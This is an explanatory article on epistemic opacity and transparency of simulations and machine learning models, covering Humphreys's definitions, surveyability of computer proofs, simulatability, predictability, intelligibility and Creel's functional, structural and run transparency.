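# Epistemic transparency of opaque computational systems, and how it differs from calculability and from understanding

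## What makes a computation opaque or transparent to a person

A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know or understand what matters in how it produces its results, and epistemically transparent to a person who does. The same program may therefore be opaque to the nurse who uses it and transparent to the engineer who wrote it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (1950–2022) gave opacity its standard definition while writing about computer simulation, and other authors have since applied the term to machine learning.

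People who build simulations and neural networks routinely call them black boxes, even though an algorithm is a finite list of exact steps, each simple enough for a machine to carry out. Greif (2022), in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that on a naive view, computer models ought to be paradigms of transparency, clearer than the loose analogies and deliberately distorted models that scientists used before computers.

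A model is a description of a phenomenon that gives people a way to study it, such as an equation for a swinging pendulum or a program that moves an imaginary atmosphere forward ten minutes at a time. *Computer Simulations in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013, revised 2026) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works out the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. Parameters are the numbers in a model, such as the pendulum's length, that determine how it responds to an input.

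A neural network is a model that consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds the products and a further constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Suppose the inputs are 2 and 4, the weights are 0.5 and −0.25, the constant is 0.1, and *f* turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The sum is 1 − 1 + 0.1, so the unit outputs 0.1, which is easy to work out by hand. In a large network, a training program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network is a very long formula whose numbers are all recorded. The handbook chapter *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* attributes the opacity of such models to this training, because there are too many weights for anyone to monitor their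 adjustment, and inspecting the finished model does not readily reveal which patterns it relies on.

### Humphreys's definitions

In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys explained transparency as people's ability to break down what happens between a model's inputs and outputs into modular steps, each of them, in the words that Greif quotes, "methodologically acceptable both individually and in combination". Approving every step individually is not enough to approve the whole calculation. For example, rounding a number to the eighth decimal place is harmless, but a million such roundings in a row may not be.

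The definition that most later authors start from comes from Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. It was a reply to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. With *R* for the set of a process's "epistemically relevant elements", the two definitions come to this:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if and only if there is at least one element of *R* that X does not know at t.
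- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's own nature makes it impossible for X to know every element of *R*.

A computation is essentially opaque to people if they cannot know all of its steps, even if they could know any one of them. Anyone with a pencil could check a single addition in a climate simulation, and perhaps a person could check any other step individually, but the difficulty is getting through all of them. Humphreys holds that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. He calls the result the anthropocentric predicament, in which people now have to judge scientific methods that exceed their own abilities.

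The definitions apply to a *process*, which largely resolves the puzzle about algorithms. Humphreys remarks that a collection of code in a file becomes a simulation only when it runs. San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, concludes from this that algorithms and equations are not opaque in themselves. Ten lines of code may be perfectly clear to a reader, but if running them takes a trillion operations, a person checking one operation a second without sleeping would need more than 31,000 years to follow the run.

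Opacity is also relative to an agent. According to Greif, individuals differ in what they know and what they want from a model, while kinds of agent differ in how much information they can handle and how complex it can be. Writers often call simulations opaque without saying to whom. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) suggests reading such remarks as claims about a human being, or a scientist, of average ability. This reading seems right and does little harm, because large simulations are opaque wherever one sets the average.

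The reference to a time allows for learning. A process that is opaque to a student in October may be transparent to them by June, unless the opacity is essential and no amount of study can remove it. Time also matters to people who must act on a result. Schliesser's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) restates Humphreys's idea as the inability to survey the steps "in a timely manner", where the person who needs them is the one responsible for the decision. For example, a two-year audit may be useless to a doctor with a patient waiting, even if it would satisfy a historian.

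The weak point of Humphreys's definition is the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". Humphreys says only that what counts as one depends on the kind of process, and gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs a certain step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to mention. Beisbart objects that this leaves the definition unclear in two ways. To "know" an element could mean knowing that it exists, what it is for, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is correct. A computation can also be divided into elements in many ways. In HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office, the elements could be as large as the whole simulated state of the climate at a given date. Such elements are plainly relevant, but there are few enough of them for a scientist to know their results from the output, so the simulation would not be opaque.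 If the elements are as small as single additions, no one can know them all, but it is doubtful that every one matters, since astronomers use telescopes without knowing every detail of how they work. Letting each agent's interests decide what is relevant does not help, because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who took no interest in its elements.

Beisbart's dilemma shows that Humphreys's definition leaves open what a person must know about a system for it not to be opaque to them, but it does not show that simulations are transparent. The person might have to know the steps of the calculation, whatever they need to foresee the output, or the reasons for the output. Whether the system is opaque to them depends on which of these is required, and much of the later disagreement about transparency is over that requirement.

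### Why publishing the code is not enough

In public debate, "transparency" usually means disclosure, as when a company opens its code or a laboratory publishes its model's weights. Burrell's (2016) *How the machine 'thinks'* helps distinguish this from epistemic transparency. It identifies three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring: corporate or state secrecy, people's lack of technical skill, and the scale and workings of machine learning systems. Disclosure removes secrecy, and training or hiring an expert makes up for missing skill. Chesterman's (2021) *Opacity* makes much the same division from a legal perspective. An order to reveal the inner workings, or help from experts, can deal with proprietary and complicated programs, but some machine learning systems may be "naturally opaque".

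Someone who downloads an openly published network has every parameter and can run the model at will. Yet even an excellent engineer would find it about as hard as before the download to explain why the network classed a particular photograph as a wolf. In *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability*, Herrera, Gama and colleagues (2026) treat opacity as a structural feature of complex models that can persist even when a system is deterministic and fully specified. A computation can also be secret without being opaque to everyone. A bank may keep its three-line rule for scoring loans secret, but the rule is entirely transparent to the staff who wrote it.

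The same thing happens in ordinary software, without any machine learning. Symons and Alvarado (2016), in *Can we trust Big Data?*, discuss legacy code, meaning old programs, often in languages that have fallen out of favour, which later programmers find hard to understand. The code can be read and it works, but sometimes no current user knows exactly how. When a critical system such as flight control cannot stop running, programmers may patch around the old code because this is cheaper and safer than replacing it. Symons and Alvarado also warn against treating "black box" as a synonym for essential opacity. Engineers often draw a component as a black box on purpose because they do not need its internal details, which they can still examine later.

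### Degrees of opacity, and whose limits are to blame

Under Humphreys's definitions, a process is either opaque to a person or not. A process with a million relevant elements is opaque to a person who knows all but one of them, just as it is to a person who knows none. San Pedro argues that opacity is better thought of as a matter of degree. The case for this rests on the variables already in the definition, which are the process, the person and the time. A person may know more of a process on Friday than on Monday, two people may know different amounts of the same process on the same day, and one person may find one process more opaque than another. Essential opacity is then a lower limit, set by the agent's nature, below which the agent cannot reduce the opacity of a process.

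Treating opacity as a matter of degree is more useful to people who work with models than the yes-or-no view, because it makes sense of partial success. It also raises the question of whether scientists can turn a process into a less opaque one by changing how they model and simulate, which San Pedro explores through the simulation of a simple pendulum. San Pedro leaves open how to measure the degrees. Counting the elements that a person does not know would require an agreed list of elements, and Beisbart objected that there isn't one.

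The accounts so far place the source of essential opacity in the agent. But Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from any agent's limits or change when those limits change, so those limits cannot explain it. Alvarado calls this opacity "agent-neutral" and "agent-independent."

A software program with 100 independent yes-or-no branches has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, or roughly 10³⁰. A machine that tested a billion paths a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by John Symons and Jack Horner that testing every path is intractable for typical scientific software. They argue that only such a test would establish how errors are distributed, because software errors do not follow the patterns that ordinary statistical sampling relies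 on. It would be strange to blame this problem on human memory or patience, since a far more capable tester would face it too.

Greif treats opacity, even in this example, as a condition of concrete agents facing concrete processes rather than a property of the system alone. It is "essential" only to the extent that those agents have no realistic means of getting past their constraints. A being with unlimited time could test every path, so agent-relative definitions like Humphreys's survive the example. But Alvarado is right that when every agent that could physically exist would meet the same obstacle, the number of paths explains the opacity better than any fact about people does. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) makes the related objection that Humphreys's focus on the agent hides the fact that building a different system is sometimes a better way to deal with opacity than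 overcoming the agent's limitations.

### Calculating, predicting and saying why

A person may be able to carry out a computation, predict its output, or explain why it produced that output. People often describe all three abilities as "knowing how the model works". The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is small enough to show each one separately. Pieces of two colours sit on a chessboard, and each moves according to a preference about how many of its neighbours share its colour. Even mild preferences produce a fully segregated board after several rounds.

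Anyone with a board and some patience can calculate the model's steps, and its first versions were worked out by hand, as Humphreys notes. Someone who has watched twenty runs and learned to expect separate blocks of colour can predict the outcome without ever having seen the rules. Explaining why the blocks form requires, roughly, the insight that a square leaving a mixed neighbourhood changes the balance for the squares it leaves behind, so that some of them now meet the condition for moving too. A person can calculate many steps by hand without noticing this.

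A calculation can be too slow to give a prediction. Humphreys points out that a weather model would be useless for forecasting if a run took a million years, however exact its steps. In other cases, a person can find out what a process will do only by running it, because there is no shortcut from the rules to the outcome. Philosophers call such outcomes weakly emergent.

People carried out calculations without understanding the whole process long before electronic computers. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes the giant mathematical tables that Gaspard de Prony organised during the French Revolution. Many human computers each did a small piece of arithmetic and needed to understand only that piece. Together they could complete the calculation, but the process was transparent only to the master mathematician who surveyed the whole. Charles Babbage used this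 arrangement as a template for his calculating engine.

Prony's mathematician knew what the sums were for. The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Humphreys quotes, imagined a case in which even an expert who had every sum would struggle to interpret them. A computer follows each molecule in a glass of water and produces only "a mountain of computer tape". Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. A physicist would use these properties to explain what the water does, but the tape does not list them by name.

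Several technical terms describe versions of these abilities. They include surveyability, for computations that people can check by hand, and simulatability, for models that a person can step through or, in experiments, whose output a person can predict. Whether either ability amounts to understanding is a separate question.

### The model and the world

Understanding a model also differs from using it to understand the world. Beisbart's terms help to separate the two. A climate simulation's *output* is a piece of data, such as the number 0.44. Its *outcome* is what the number describes inside the model, an average sea-level rise of 0.44 metres over a certain period. The *result* is what scientists conclude about the actual oceans. Someone may understand very well why the model yields 0.44 but have no good reason to think that actual sea levels will rise by that much.

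The philosopher Florian Boge names the corresponding kinds of opacity, and Greif adopts his terms. A model is *h-opaque* to people who have no insight into how it operates, and *w-opaque* to people who have no insight into what it represents. The two often occur together, but neither requires the other. A model whose workings nobody can follow may still give predictions that make sense to a scientist, and learning more about the workings of a w-opaque model may not make it intelligible.

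Greif traces part of this to the generality of computers. The modeller picks each part of a traditional scientific model for its likeness to something in the world, so the parts themselves represent something. Additions and memory cells have no such likeness. The same elementary operations can be used to model galaxies or bank loans, and different sets of operations can do the same job, so the steps alone do not determine what a computation is about. Humphreys's definitions concern the model, because they are about the path from its input to its output. A person who managed to follow every addition in HadCM3 would know how the program arrived at 0.44, but would still need tide gauges, ice cores and physics to judge whether to raise the sea wall.

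## Transparency as following the calculation or predicting the result

The two least demanding standards of transparency are that a person can follow the calculation from the input to the output, and that a person can predict the output by any means. Neither standard involves reasons or explanations.

Both standards are definite and easy to test. Suppose a hospital scores patients' risk with a formula. To test whether a nurse can follow the calculation, an examiner can give the nurse the formula and a patient's record, ask for the score to be worked out by hand, and compare it with the computer's. To test whether the nurse can predict the result, the examiner asks for the score before the computer runs. It doesn't matter whether the nurse gets it from arithmetic or from having seen a thousand patients.

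Neither test requires a theory of understanding, which is an advantage because philosophers do not agree on one. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, in their introduction to a volume of essays, *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, think that no single definition will fit all of science. They also recount that Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation dominated the field until the 1970s, gave understanding little room because he took words like "comprehensible" to describe people's psychology rather than the logic of an explanation. A person can feel that they understand and be wrong, but confidence is not enough to get a hundred outputs right in a row. Michael Scriven, an early critic of Hempel, objected that understanding is as testable as knowledge, since teachers test it in examinations. He is right, but examinations test it by setting tasks, and few tasks are as easy to mark as calculating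 or predicting an output.

### Proofs that nobody can check by hand

The idea of a calculation that people can follow from end to end came into this debate from the philosophy of mathematics. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They argued by contradiction, assuming that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest of them. They listed local arrangements of regions, at least one of which must occur in any such map, and showed that none can occur in the smallest one, so no such map exists. Secco and Pereira (2017) relate in *Proofs Versus Experiments* that Alfred Kempe's failed attempt of 1879 used only four cases. Appel and Haken needed more than a thousand, which only a computer could get through.

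The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand. In 1979 he argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not surveyable, although it convinced people and they could in principle write it out in formal logic, as with a traditional proof. The proof relied on a computer run for the part that mathematicians could not check by hand, and people trust computers because of evidence about how the machines behave, much as they trust laboratory instruments. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first theorem that mathematicians knew partly by experiment.

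Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A student who cannot follow a mathematician's long argument has no reason to call it a new kind of proof, and the same goes for mathematicians who cannot follow a computer's. As Beisbart reads this reply, Appel and Haken did survey every case with a computer's help, and one could take a similar view of simulations. This is a good defence of the theorem, but it would make surveyability useless as a standard of transparency. If a second computer may do the surveying, almost any program that someone can run twice is surveyable, so the definition has to keep the words "by hand".

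Being able to follow a calculation does not make it more reliable. Appel recalled an early talk about the proof at which listeners over forty could not believe that a computer's proof was correct, while those under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were correct. Dag Prawitz, another philosopher in the dispute, agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem rests partly on experience, but thought that a computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a person's.

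Secco and Pereira also point out that Tymoczko used "survey" for two different abilities, taking in a proof as a whole and checking it step by step. They suggest separating these with the philosopher Bassler's terms. A proof is *locally* surveyable if people can check each step against the rules, and *globally* surveyable if they can grasp why the steps are sufficient to prove the theorem. Following the calculation requires only local surveyability, since a clerk could check every step without knowing what the theorem is about. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who made surveyability central to his philosophy of mathematics, meant something different by it. According to Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, Wittgenstein wanted people to be able to recognise a proof and reproduce it, whether or not it was short or easy.

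Computer proofs have since become much longer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, written with the AI model Claude. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts that it consisted of a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Within a day dozens of people had rebuilt it on their own machines, and several independently written checking programs had accepted it. Nobody had yet written the argument out for human readers, and Alpöge said that he had not mastered the surrounding mathematics. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need more than 16 years to read it all. Five days later a rewrite appeared with a compact edition of 112,827 lines, which the same reader could finish in about 40 days. So whether people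 can survey a proof depends partly on how it is written.

Confidence in such a proof rests on the checking program and the formal statement, which people can still survey. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that Lean's checking program is deliberately small so that people can audit it. Someone must also compare the formal statement with the intended claim, which takes much less time than checking the proof. *Annals of Mathematics* similarly applies the word "surveyable" to computer code. Its policy on computer-assisted proofs, which *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes, requires that an interested person can "readily check that the code is essentially operating as claimed". A reader can do that without following the run. By Tymoczko's definition, Alpöge's seventeen million lines are in practice opaque to everyone, although nobody has serious grounds for doubting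 the theorem.

### Simulations as justifications that are too long to check

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, extend surveyability from proofs to computer simulations. They start from Humphreys's definition and define its two vague terms, "know" and "epistemically relevant elements". They treat the process as a justification, an argument from premises to a conclusion. In a simulation, the premises are the starting conditions and the model's assumptions, and the conclusion is the output. The relevant elements are the steps of this argument, and knowing them means being able to access and survey them. A process is therefore opaque to a person at a given time if the person cannot then access and survey all the steps of the justification.

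A person may be unable to follow a calculation because the computer produces and discards its intermediate results too fast for anyone to see them. Even with a complete record of those results, a person may still be unable to check every one against the rules.

What counts as a step depends on what the person already knows. Durán and Formanek give the example of a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who knows how it works may take its result as justified without tracing its inner workings each time. If this person also knows the rest of the hardware and writes a machine-code program that prints "hello world", the run is not opaque to them, because they can justify every step. With a larger program, justifying every step would take too long.

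Durán and Formanek call a justification surveyable if it is finite in length and someone can check it in a finite time. Every program that eventually stops would meet this definition if it were taken literally. They add that the limit depends on the agent, and for humans it depends on what people can do with limited time and mental capacity. The limit is therefore vague, but this does little harm because the simulations in dispute far exceed any sensible limit.

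Julian Newman, whom Durán and Formanek discuss, argues that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering, and that a program with a good modular structure is not opaque. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers build modules precisely so that whoever uses one can ignore the details inside it, even though the program could not run without them. Modules do let a person follow a long program in outline and find errors faster, but following the outline is less than following the calculation.

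### Beisbart's two objections

Beisbart grants that Durán and Formanek escape the dilemma Humphreys faced, in which large elements of a computation are easy to know and small ones seem not to matter. A scientist may be able to read the state of a simulated climate from the output, but checking by hand that it follows from the previous state would mean doing all the arithmetic in between. The whole computation is too long to check, however one divides it. The small steps also matter, because the argument depends on every one of them.

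People can reasonably treat a component as a single step only if what they know about it justifies the output it gives. A half-adder has only four possible inputs, so someone who knows the circuit can be sure of its result in every case. A climate scientist who knows how an equation-solving program works can't be sure of the result of a particular run, because rounding errors or a mistake in the code may have spoiled it. Defenders of the definition can therefore count the half-adder as one step without counting the whole program as one, which would make the simulation transparent and bring back the dilemma.

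Beisbart also objects that simulation scientists learn nothing new from the definition. They have long distinguished *validation*, checking whether a model fits the world, from *verification*, checking whether the program solves the model's equations correctly. Checking that the output follows from the model's assumptions is verification, so calling a simulation opaque in Durán and Formanek's sense only means that nobody can verify it by hand. Scientists already know this, which is why they test the program on problems with known solutions.

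Durán and Formanek could accept all of this, since a definition can reasonably pick out something practitioners already deal with. The link to verification makes the standard more definite and separates transparency from truth about the world. A physicist may simulate particles that attract each other under an invented law of gravity, and whether anyone can check the derivation doesn't depend on whether the law is true. The test problems also don't make the simulation surveyable. They show that the program was right in those cases, but scientists still need a reason to believe its results in untested cases. Durán and Formanek look for that reason in the reliability of the process.

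Beisbart's better argument is that simulations may be hard to grasp for reasons other than their length, so a definition that builds in one cause of opacity will miss the others. How serious that omission is depends on whether people who could check every step would still lack something important.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo, in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity* (2022), widen the definition in a different direction. They argue that an algorithm consists of an input, a procedure and an output, and that it is opaque to anyone who lacks a justification for any one of these. In symbols, with K for knowing, E for having evidence and B for believing, it is opaque to a person when

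¬K(input) ∨ ¬E(procedure) ∨ ¬B(output)

Their example is a neural network that recognises faces. A user may not know which images its designers trained it on or what its inner layers do. The user may also see that two photographs show the same person when the network classifies them as different people.

The condition on inputs adds something, because someone could follow every multiplication in the network and still not know what data had shaped its weights. The condition on outputs seems to be a mistake. If a diner adds up a restaurant bill correctly but refuses to believe the total, the sum is still not opaque to the diner. The condition on the procedure shows how hard it is to define transparency without relying on understanding. Kubyshkina and Petrolo explain having evidence for a procedure as having "an understanding of a particular way of producing an output", which is close to what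 the simpler standards were meant to avoid.

### Stepping through a machine learning model

In machine learning, the best-known version of the standard is simulatability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) counts a model as transparent in the strictest sense if a person can take in the whole model at once. This suggests that someone with the input and the model's parameters should be able to step through every calculation in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton argues that, given human limits, people can disagree about it by only several orders of magnitude. Whether the limit is a minute or a week, which is about ten thousand times as long, a person could not work through a network that needs a billion multiplications.

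Simulatability depends on a model's size more than on its type. Lipton denies that decision trees (which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions), lists of rules or linear models (which add up weighted inputs) are interpretable by nature. He holds that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, although people often call trees interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable. For example, a network with three inputs, two units in the middle and one output unit has only eight weights and three constants, so a person could work through it in a few minutes. A full tree that puts each case through 20 questions contains more than a million questions.

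But classifying one case with that tree means answering only 20 questions, which is quicker than doing the network's arithmetic. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single output. A bank clerk who must explain one refusal needs only that applicant's path through the tree, while an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats applicants in general needs the whole tree.

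Lipton describes two further notions of transparency. A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one question in a decision tree might pick out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Such explanations can mislead, because the meaning of a parameter can depend on the rest of the model. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Vulnerable people may be more likely to get vaccinated, so a model without those inputs can give vaccination a positive weight, as if it raised the risk of flu.

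*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even with new data. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could give such a guarantee for deep networks. The guarantee is useful to people who retrain a model regularly, but it does not help anyone follow what a trained model does with a particular input. Lipton adds that humans have none of these forms of transparency, although people often accept their decisions.

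A model that people can step through can still be accurate. *How transparency changed over time* describes a 2018 contest in which teams had to predict credit risk and explain their predictions. The winners used a simple two-layer model that adds up separate contributions, with competitive accuracy. But according to the same post, this approach stops working when the inputs are as complicated as images, because no one can keep track of the computation.

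### Simulating a decision and simulating the theory behind it

Strong game-playing programs raise a problem for simulatability. Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move by exploring many ways the game could continue and favouring moves that turn out well. Its rules can be taught in an afternoon, but no one could carry out a powerful search by hand in a reasonable time. The LessWrong post *One way to think about ML transparency* points out that a person who could do so would be able to beat the program by copying it. It concludes that the usual definition wrongly counts such programs as uninterpretable.

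It distinguishes two abilities. *Decision simulatability* is the ability to step through the algorithm and arrive at the same output for any input. *Theory simulatability* is the ability to study the algorithm for a few hours, give up all the materials, and then operate it with a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. Tree search passes this second test, but a large neural network fails because nobody can memorise its weights, and a person without them would not know how to continue.

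One reader of the post suggested that the real difference is compressibility, meaning how short a description of the algorithm can be, since anyone with enough paper can carry out any algorithm. The author agreed that compressibility is similar to transparency. Another reader pointed out that large decision trees also fail the test, since no one could remember all the questions. A reader also argued that someone could memorise how the network was trained and train it again from the same data. The author replied that this would make the training transparent, but not the trained model.

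Despite these objections, the proposal still works as a test of whether a person can hold a method in their head, which requires more than the ability to follow written instructions. But passing this test does not mean the person can predict the output. Someone who knows tree search perfectly may have no idea which move it will choose in a difficult position.

The post also describes a way to train networks so that people can follow them more easily. Mike Wu and colleagues penalised a network during training if only a large decision tree could approximate it. The resulting networks agreed with their trees on about 85 to 90 per cent of test examples. A person who steps through such a tree follows a different calculation from the network's and sometimes gets a different answer. The tree is therefore better seen as a way to predict the network's output than as a way to follow its calculation.

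### Predicting the output

Some researchers define interpretability as the degree to which a person can consistently predict a model's output, and experimenters often measure simulatability in this way. Unlike a standard that requires following the calculation, this one applies to a model of any size, and to one whose owner keeps the parameters secret. It is also closer to what users need. Lipton observes that people who rely on a model may care about which cases it gets right as well as how often it is right. A doctor who can predict that a diagnostic program will misread scans of children knows when to ignore it, and would gain little from following its calculation.

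Examiners testing how well a person can predict a program's results have to compare the predictions with what simple guessing would achieve. If a program finds a rare disease in one patient in a hundred, someone who always predicts "healthy" will be right 99 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the program. Examiners also have to choose the inputs and decide whether the person must predict the exact number or only whether it will go up or down.

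Scientists do learn to predict models they cannot follow. Lenhard (2005), in *Surprised by a Nanowire*, discusses a simulation that Uzi Landman and colleagues published in 1990. It modelled, atom by atom, a nickel tip moving close to a sheet of gold. The simulated gold atoms jumped across to the tip, and when the tip withdrew, they formed a wire about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) wide. This amazed Landman, who said "gold is not supposed to do this". Microscope experiments confirmed the effect some years later.

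The physical laws in the simulation were well known, but Landman had not foreseen the wire. Lenhard speaks of a "complexity barrier", meaning that the equations are too hard to solve, so people cannot work out the behaviour from the laws just by thinking. They can, however, vary the simulation and watch what happens. In another of Landman's simulations, a lubricant squeezed into a very narrow gap between two sliding surfaces formed ordered layers, which increased the friction. Landman's group broke up the layers and lowered the friction again by making the width of the gap oscillate. According to Lenhard, researchers who experiment this way develop a feeling for how the model behaves, which lets them control the phenomenon even though the model remains opaque.

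Lenhard calls this pragmatic understanding, and its aim is to find design rules that are stable enough for building things. People who work this way accept a model as a whole because its overall behaviour is right, rather than approving it step by step, as surveyability would require. Lenhard notes that medical researchers have long done much the same with laboratory animals, whose bodies remain opaque to them in important respects. Lenhard admits that others may deny that this is understanding in the strict sense, and at one point calls it "a kind of surrogate". It is still convincing as an account of predictability. It also shows that the ability to predict can come late, since Landman could not have passed a prediction test before the first run.

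### Seeing the consequences without calculating

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks set a higher standard, which they call intelligibility. A theory is intelligible to scientists who can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as fast-moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Lenhard traces the same idea to the physicists Paul Dirac and Richard Feynman. Feynman said he understood an equation if he could work out what its solution would be like "without actually solving it".

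This standard differs from calculability, because solving the equations is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting it. A clerk may solve the gas equations correctly for a hundred cases and never notice that heat raises pressure, while the physicist sees this without solving any. The standard also requires more than prediction. Someone who has only watched a pressure gauge on many hot days could predict the rise just as well, but the physicist gets it from the theory. Lenhard says that simulation reverses Feynman's account. Feynman used insight into an equation to avoid the calculation, whereas Landman let the computer calculate and got a feeling for the consequences from the results.

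Intelligibility is harder to test than prediction because it depends on the skills and habits of a theory's users. De Regt and colleagues recall that in the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin accepted that he understood something in physics only if he could make a mechanical model of it. In the 1920s Erwin Schrödinger complained that nobody could visualise Werner Heisenberg's version of quantum theory, and Heisenberg answered that a theory could provide understanding without being visualisable. Heisenberg's theory would have failed Kelvin's test. Intelligibility is still not arbitrary, because people either can or cannot foresee what a theory implies, though they may do so in very different ways.

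Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025), argues that accounts like Lenhard's, which equate understanding with being able to do something, are too weak. Someone with perfect eyesight can see more detail than someone with slightly worse eyesight, but does not understand more. A radiologist's ability to spot tumours in X-rays does count as understanding, because the radiologist learned to do this through deliberate practice and controls how they do it. Stuart therefore defines pragmatic understanding of a system as having the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for one's goals, and deserving credit for gaining them. Scientists who have learned to use an AI program well can understand it in this sense even if its workings are opaque to them. The program itself cannot have such understanding, in Stuart's view, because current AI systems are not responsible for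 their abilities.

The condition about credit seems irrelevant to a standard of transparency. If one person learned to predict a model through years of work and another woke up with the same skill, the model would be equally transparent to both. The condition would also be difficult to test, since correct predictions don't show whether the person deserves credit for them. The requirement that the skill be robust is more useful, and examiners can test it by changing the circumstances. A loan officer who can predict a program's decisions only for applicants with steady salaries has a less robust skill than one who can also predict them for self-employed applicants.

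## Transparency as having the right explanation

A loan officer who can predict every application a computer system will refuse may still be unable to tell an applicant why. Several philosophers therefore hold that a system is transparent to people who have, or can get, the right kind of explanation, meaning information about why or how a result came about. They disagree about which kind is right, and even about whether a list of several million weights can count as an explanation.

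### The algorithm, the code and the run

Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, register 600 million collisions a second, and software discards all but about 100 of them. Some physicists called the idea of giving this job to neural networks "a nightmare", because nobody could reconstruct why a network had discarded a particular collision. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, argues that these physicists are right to want more transparency. Many scientific explanations identify the parts of a thing and how they act on one another, and someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot give such an explanation. Transparency also helps people find *artifacts*, Creel's term for results or behaviour that a system's designers did not expect or want, and scientists often have no other way to check a computed result.

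Creel distinguishes three things that a person may know about a program:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm that the program carries out, meaning the general rules by which it turns inputs into outputs.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data.

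Genetic programming often produces programs without functional transparency. The computer assembles fragments of code into many programs and tests them on a task. It then swaps fragments among the best ones, alters some at random and repeats the process. The final program may be so long and unintuitive that its makers know what general type of algorithm it is but not the algorithm itself. People may also not know the full algorithm of a program they wrote. Climate models grow as scientists add sub-models of clouds, sea ice or vegetation, and programmers use *kludges*, patches with no theoretical justification, to make the pieces work together. A kludge may change what the whole program does, making a simple description of the model inaccurate, even though it doesn't improve how the model represents raindrops or ocean currents.

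A person may also know what a program is supposed to calculate without knowing how the code does it. Astronomers working on the Dark Energy Survey calculated the same quantities with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. They compared the results and found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about.

Even perfect code can give a bad result on a particular run. Cosmic rays can flip stored bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could discover this by reading the program. Bad results can also come from the data. Some courts use risk scores that rely on how many times a defendant has been arrested before. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same offences, the scores will be biased against that group. To find the bias, people need to know how the data were collected.

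Creel holds that a person can have any one of these forms of transparency without the others. Creel argues that people can trace almost any program step by step and often learn little from it, whereas Humphreys had expected that dividing a computation into acceptable steps would also reveal its algorithm. In a small neural network, a person can follow every unit's response to a photograph and still not know why the network classified it correctly or how much each unit contributed. Being able to trace one run is an especially weak test of transparency, because the only run a person can trace may be one that ends immediately in an error message.

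Knowing which part of a model explains its success is not enough either. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg would say that scientists understand a climate model if they can tell how much each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures. Creel compares this with the economist Ray Fair's model of elections, in which a strong economy gets the governing party re-elected. It is obvious which part of the model makes the prediction, but political scientists still want to know why a strong economy wins votes.

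Creel's claim of complete independence goes slightly too far. It is hard to see how someone could know how code realises an algorithm without knowing which algorithm it is. The person who traces the small network knows the code, but Creel says structural transparency requires more than the ability to read code. Creel is still right in practice, because following the steps does not guarantee knowledge of the general rule, and a flipped bit can produce a wrong result even for someone who knows the rule.

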